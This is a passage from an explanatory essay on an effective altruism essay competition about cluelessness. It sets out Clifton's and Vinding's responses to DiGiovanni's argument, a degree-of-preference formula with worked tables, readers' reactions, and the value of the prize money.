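Clifton called this "a really neat argument" but said it hadn't changed his mind. An option that is best on one function may be terrible on another. For example, staying at a relatively responsible AI company might be best on one function, while leaving to campaign for a pause in AI development might be best on another. Clifton doesn't want such weak support to override other moral views. He also doubts that people can tell which options are best on some function. Thornley's most plausible candidates are extreme acts, such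 as giving away all one's money, but he admits that even these have close rivals, such as giving it all away a millisecond later.

Clifton is also reluctant to accept that anyone must prefer the coin toss. If the coin lands heads, the plan is to fund A, which is worth 10 or 0, but A is still incomparable with the safe option worth 4. The trustees therefore have no reason to follow the result, even though they had a reason to toss the coin. The sealed grants produced a similar oddity. This objection matters less to a foundation than to someone choosing a career, because a foundation can sign agreements that take effect automatically or split its money at the start.

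### Preferring a grant by degrees

Vinding (2026), in *Defusing cluelessness with degrees of justification*, rejects maximality instead. Like Lewis, he objects that a single function that ranks the options differently from the rest can prevent any preference. He adds that a tiny piece of evidence can then create a preference. Suppose a grant is worth anything from −0.001 to +1,000,000. Under maximality, making the grant and refusing it are incomparable. If a faint clue raises the lower figure to +0.001, maximality requires the grant, although all the earlier evidence in its favour had made no difference.

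Vinding thinks that preference should come in degrees. As an example of how to measure it, he suggests comparing the midpoints of the two options' ranges of expected value. If *M* is the midpoint of a range and *h* is half its width, the degree of preference for A over B is

(*M*(A) − *M*(B)) ÷ (*h*(A) + *h*(B)).

Suppose A is worth from −2 to 10 and B from −3 to 5. The midpoints, 4 and 1, differ by 3, and the half-widths, 6 and 4, add up to 10, so A is preferable to degree 3 ÷ 10, or 0.3. If one option is better on every function, the preference is complete, as it is under maximality.

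Refusing a grant has a midpoint and half-width of 0, so the formula gives these results for some of the earlier examples:

| Grant, compared with refusing | Range of values | Degree of preference for the grant |
|---|---|---|
| Clinics | −2 to +4 | +0.33 |
| Bed nets, near-term benefit of 2 | −38 to +42 | +0.05 |
| Bed nets, near-term benefit of 10 | −30 to +50 | +0.25 |
| AI control research, DiGiovanni's first pair | −0.0122 to +0.0058 | −0.36 |

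GiveWell's estimates become relevant again because a larger near-term benefit strengthens the preference for the nets even though their long-run effects are still unknown. The formula gives −0.36, which counts against the control research, but this result means very little because the two values used are only DiGiovanni's illustrations.

Vinding recommends spreading money across options according to how strong the case for each is, rather than putting it all on the option with the highest score. He thinks the case is strongest for research that improves comparisons between options, and for building up money and skilled people for later use. A foundation that shared his view could hold some of its money without having to show that this was better on every function.

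Mogensen was unsure how to understand a preference that comes in degrees. Maximality is meant to answer whether someone should prefer A to B, which looks like a yes-or-no question. Clifton's objection is that the formula violates independence, the principle that the worst-case rule also violated. Vinding gives an example with four functions, retold here with a second funder who will make a grant of their own whatever the foundation does. That grant is worth −1 on the first two functions and +1 on the others:

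| Function | A | B | A plus the other grant | B plus the other grant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| Second | −1 | 0 | −2 | −1 |
| Third | −1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Fourth | −1 | −2 | 0 | −1 |
| Midpoint of the range | 0 | −1 | −1 | 0 |

If the foundation ignores the other funder's grant, A is preferable to degree 0.5. If it counts that grant, B is preferable to degree 0.5, although the grant adds the same amount to both options. Vinding replies that maximality doesn't rank A and B in either case, and that it isn't obvious that the background should be irrelevant while the outcomes are still uncertain. Clifton would rather take the midpoint of the differences between A and B. These run from −1 to +1 with or without the other grant, so the midpoint is 0 and neither option is preferable. But that rule can lead to cycles, as bracketing did with X, Y and Z.

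Clifton and DiGiovanni think the ends of the ranges are too vague for the formula to help. If the lower end of A's range could as easily be −12 as −2, the degree of preference for A over B in the first example could be anywhere from −0.13 to 0.3. DiGiovanni says that when he considers an action's total consequences, he sees no reason to think the upper end is further from zero than the lower one. Vinding answers that the arguments for building up knowledge and resources are stronger than those against. He accepts that some comparisons will remain too vague to decide, but expects far fewer of them than under maximality.

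The midpoint also gives outliers a lot of influence, even though the proposal is meant to reduce it. If 99 functions value a grant at +10 and one values it at −12, the midpoint is −1 and the formula favours refusing. Under maximality, the outlier could stop the foundation from preferring the grant, but couldn't make it prefer refusing. Vinding doesn't claim that the midpoint is the best measure. Lewis's weighted average would avoid this problem, but somebody would have to choose the weights.

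### What readers said they had changed

Someone in the same thread as *Why complete cluelessness is counterintuitive to me* asked whether DiGiovanni's posts had changed readers' minds about which causes to prioritise. One reader found them "quite electrifying" and said they would otherwise have been "significantly likelier to work on AI safety", particularly on preventing AI from causing suffering on a vast scale. This reader now works on animal welfare, but already had it in mind, so they might not have chosen AI safety even without the posts. Another said that thinking about cluelessness had changed their priorities somewhat, but that these posts had less effect.

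One commenter in *Cluelessness Critiques Week*, the event's discussion thread, wrote that the essays had made them much more convinced that cluelessness is widespread and had pushed them towards near-term causes. But this commenter still thinks that giving 10% of their income to GiveDirectly is better than taking a nice holiday, on every credence function they consider plausible. Another commenter replied that such donations may increase the number of farmed animals, or bring AI risks slightly nearer by adding to the population.

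DiGiovanni's conclusion doesn't by itself support switching from AI safety to animal welfare or cash transfers, because it applies to those causes too. Someone who switches causes because of it needs a further assumption. The GiveDirectly donor thinks that people can compare some pairs of actions, and others may be relying on something like bracketing.

We can't infer from these replies how often the argument changes people's plans. The people who answered had read a long series of philosophical posts and chosen to discuss it, while readers who went on working in AI safety as before had less reason to reply. People also have trouble knowing what they would have done without the argument. The question came with a poll, but one participant complained that the meaning of the scale's midpoint was unclear.

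### What the prize money bought

Macroscopic spent $7,000 on prizes, as well as some staff time, but the entrants' time was probably worth more than both combined. If an essay took ten hours on average, the entrants spent 760 hours writing, and the essay prizes came to about $72 per entry.

Tremlett and Aldred had said that the entries could in principle influence Macroscopic's funding priorities, though the bar was high. Suppose that a funder with $10 million to give away could do 5% more good with it after a decisive critique, and that it values this at $500,000. If *x* is the probability that the competition produces such a critique, the competition is worth running when

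500,000*x* > 7,000 + 50,000*x*,

or when *x* is above about 1.6%. The $50,000 hardly affects this threshold because the funder pays it only if the competition succeeds. On these invented figures, it was a cheap way to look for an answer.

It is harder to say what a funder should learn from the fact that nobody won, because that depends on how likely a flawed argument was to be refuted to these judges' satisfaction. Suppose the funder initially gave DiGiovanni's argument a 50% chance of being sound. If a flawed argument had a 50% chance of being refuted, the funder's credence should rise to 67%. If that chance was 10%, the credence should rise to only 53%.

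The lower figure seems more realistic, because DiGiovanni rejects the kind of counterexample that most people would find convincing. In *Cluelessness Critiques Week*, a commenter asked him to compare two actions: killing the 100 people who are doing most to help others compare the value of actions, and giving those people $10 million that would otherwise pay for torture. DiGiovanni finds it very hard to deny that people should choose the second, all things considered, but he doesn't think its total consequences justify the preference. He says a counterexample could in principle persuade him, but that none so far has answered his reasons for thinking such consequences too hard to compare.

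*Why I favor fallibilism over cluelessness*, which was written too late to enter, compares worries about cluelessness with radical scepticism about the external world. It warns that people who had to give up every conclusion they couldn't prove to an opponent's satisfaction would have almost no beliefs left. The competition set a standard close to that, because entrants had to persuade the argument's own author. But the choice of judges also had advantages. If DiGiovanni had announced that somebody had refuted him, readers would have had little reason to suspect him of favouring the critics. And because Clifton directs Macroscopic's grants, persuading him might have changed what it funded. Adding a judge who already doubted the argument would have made the lack of a winner more informative.

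The competition moved DiGiovanni towards bottom-up bracketing and prompted Clifton to consider thinking harder about whether a rule like Vinding's could settle some cases. Aldred and Tremlett announced no change in Macroscopic's grants. Aldred had also hoped to find at least one new researcher worth funding for longer, and was "cautiously optimistic" about this. Such a researcher could easily be worth more to the funder than any of the essays.

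DiGiovanni published *Clarifying some misunderstandings of the unawareness argument* on 1 September to correct important misreadings he had noticed in several entries. It is the latest item in *Cluelessness Critiques Week* (2026), the EA Forum's list of the entries and related posts. An essay that attacks a misreading doesn't test the argument itself, so there were fewer than 76 serious attempts to refute it.
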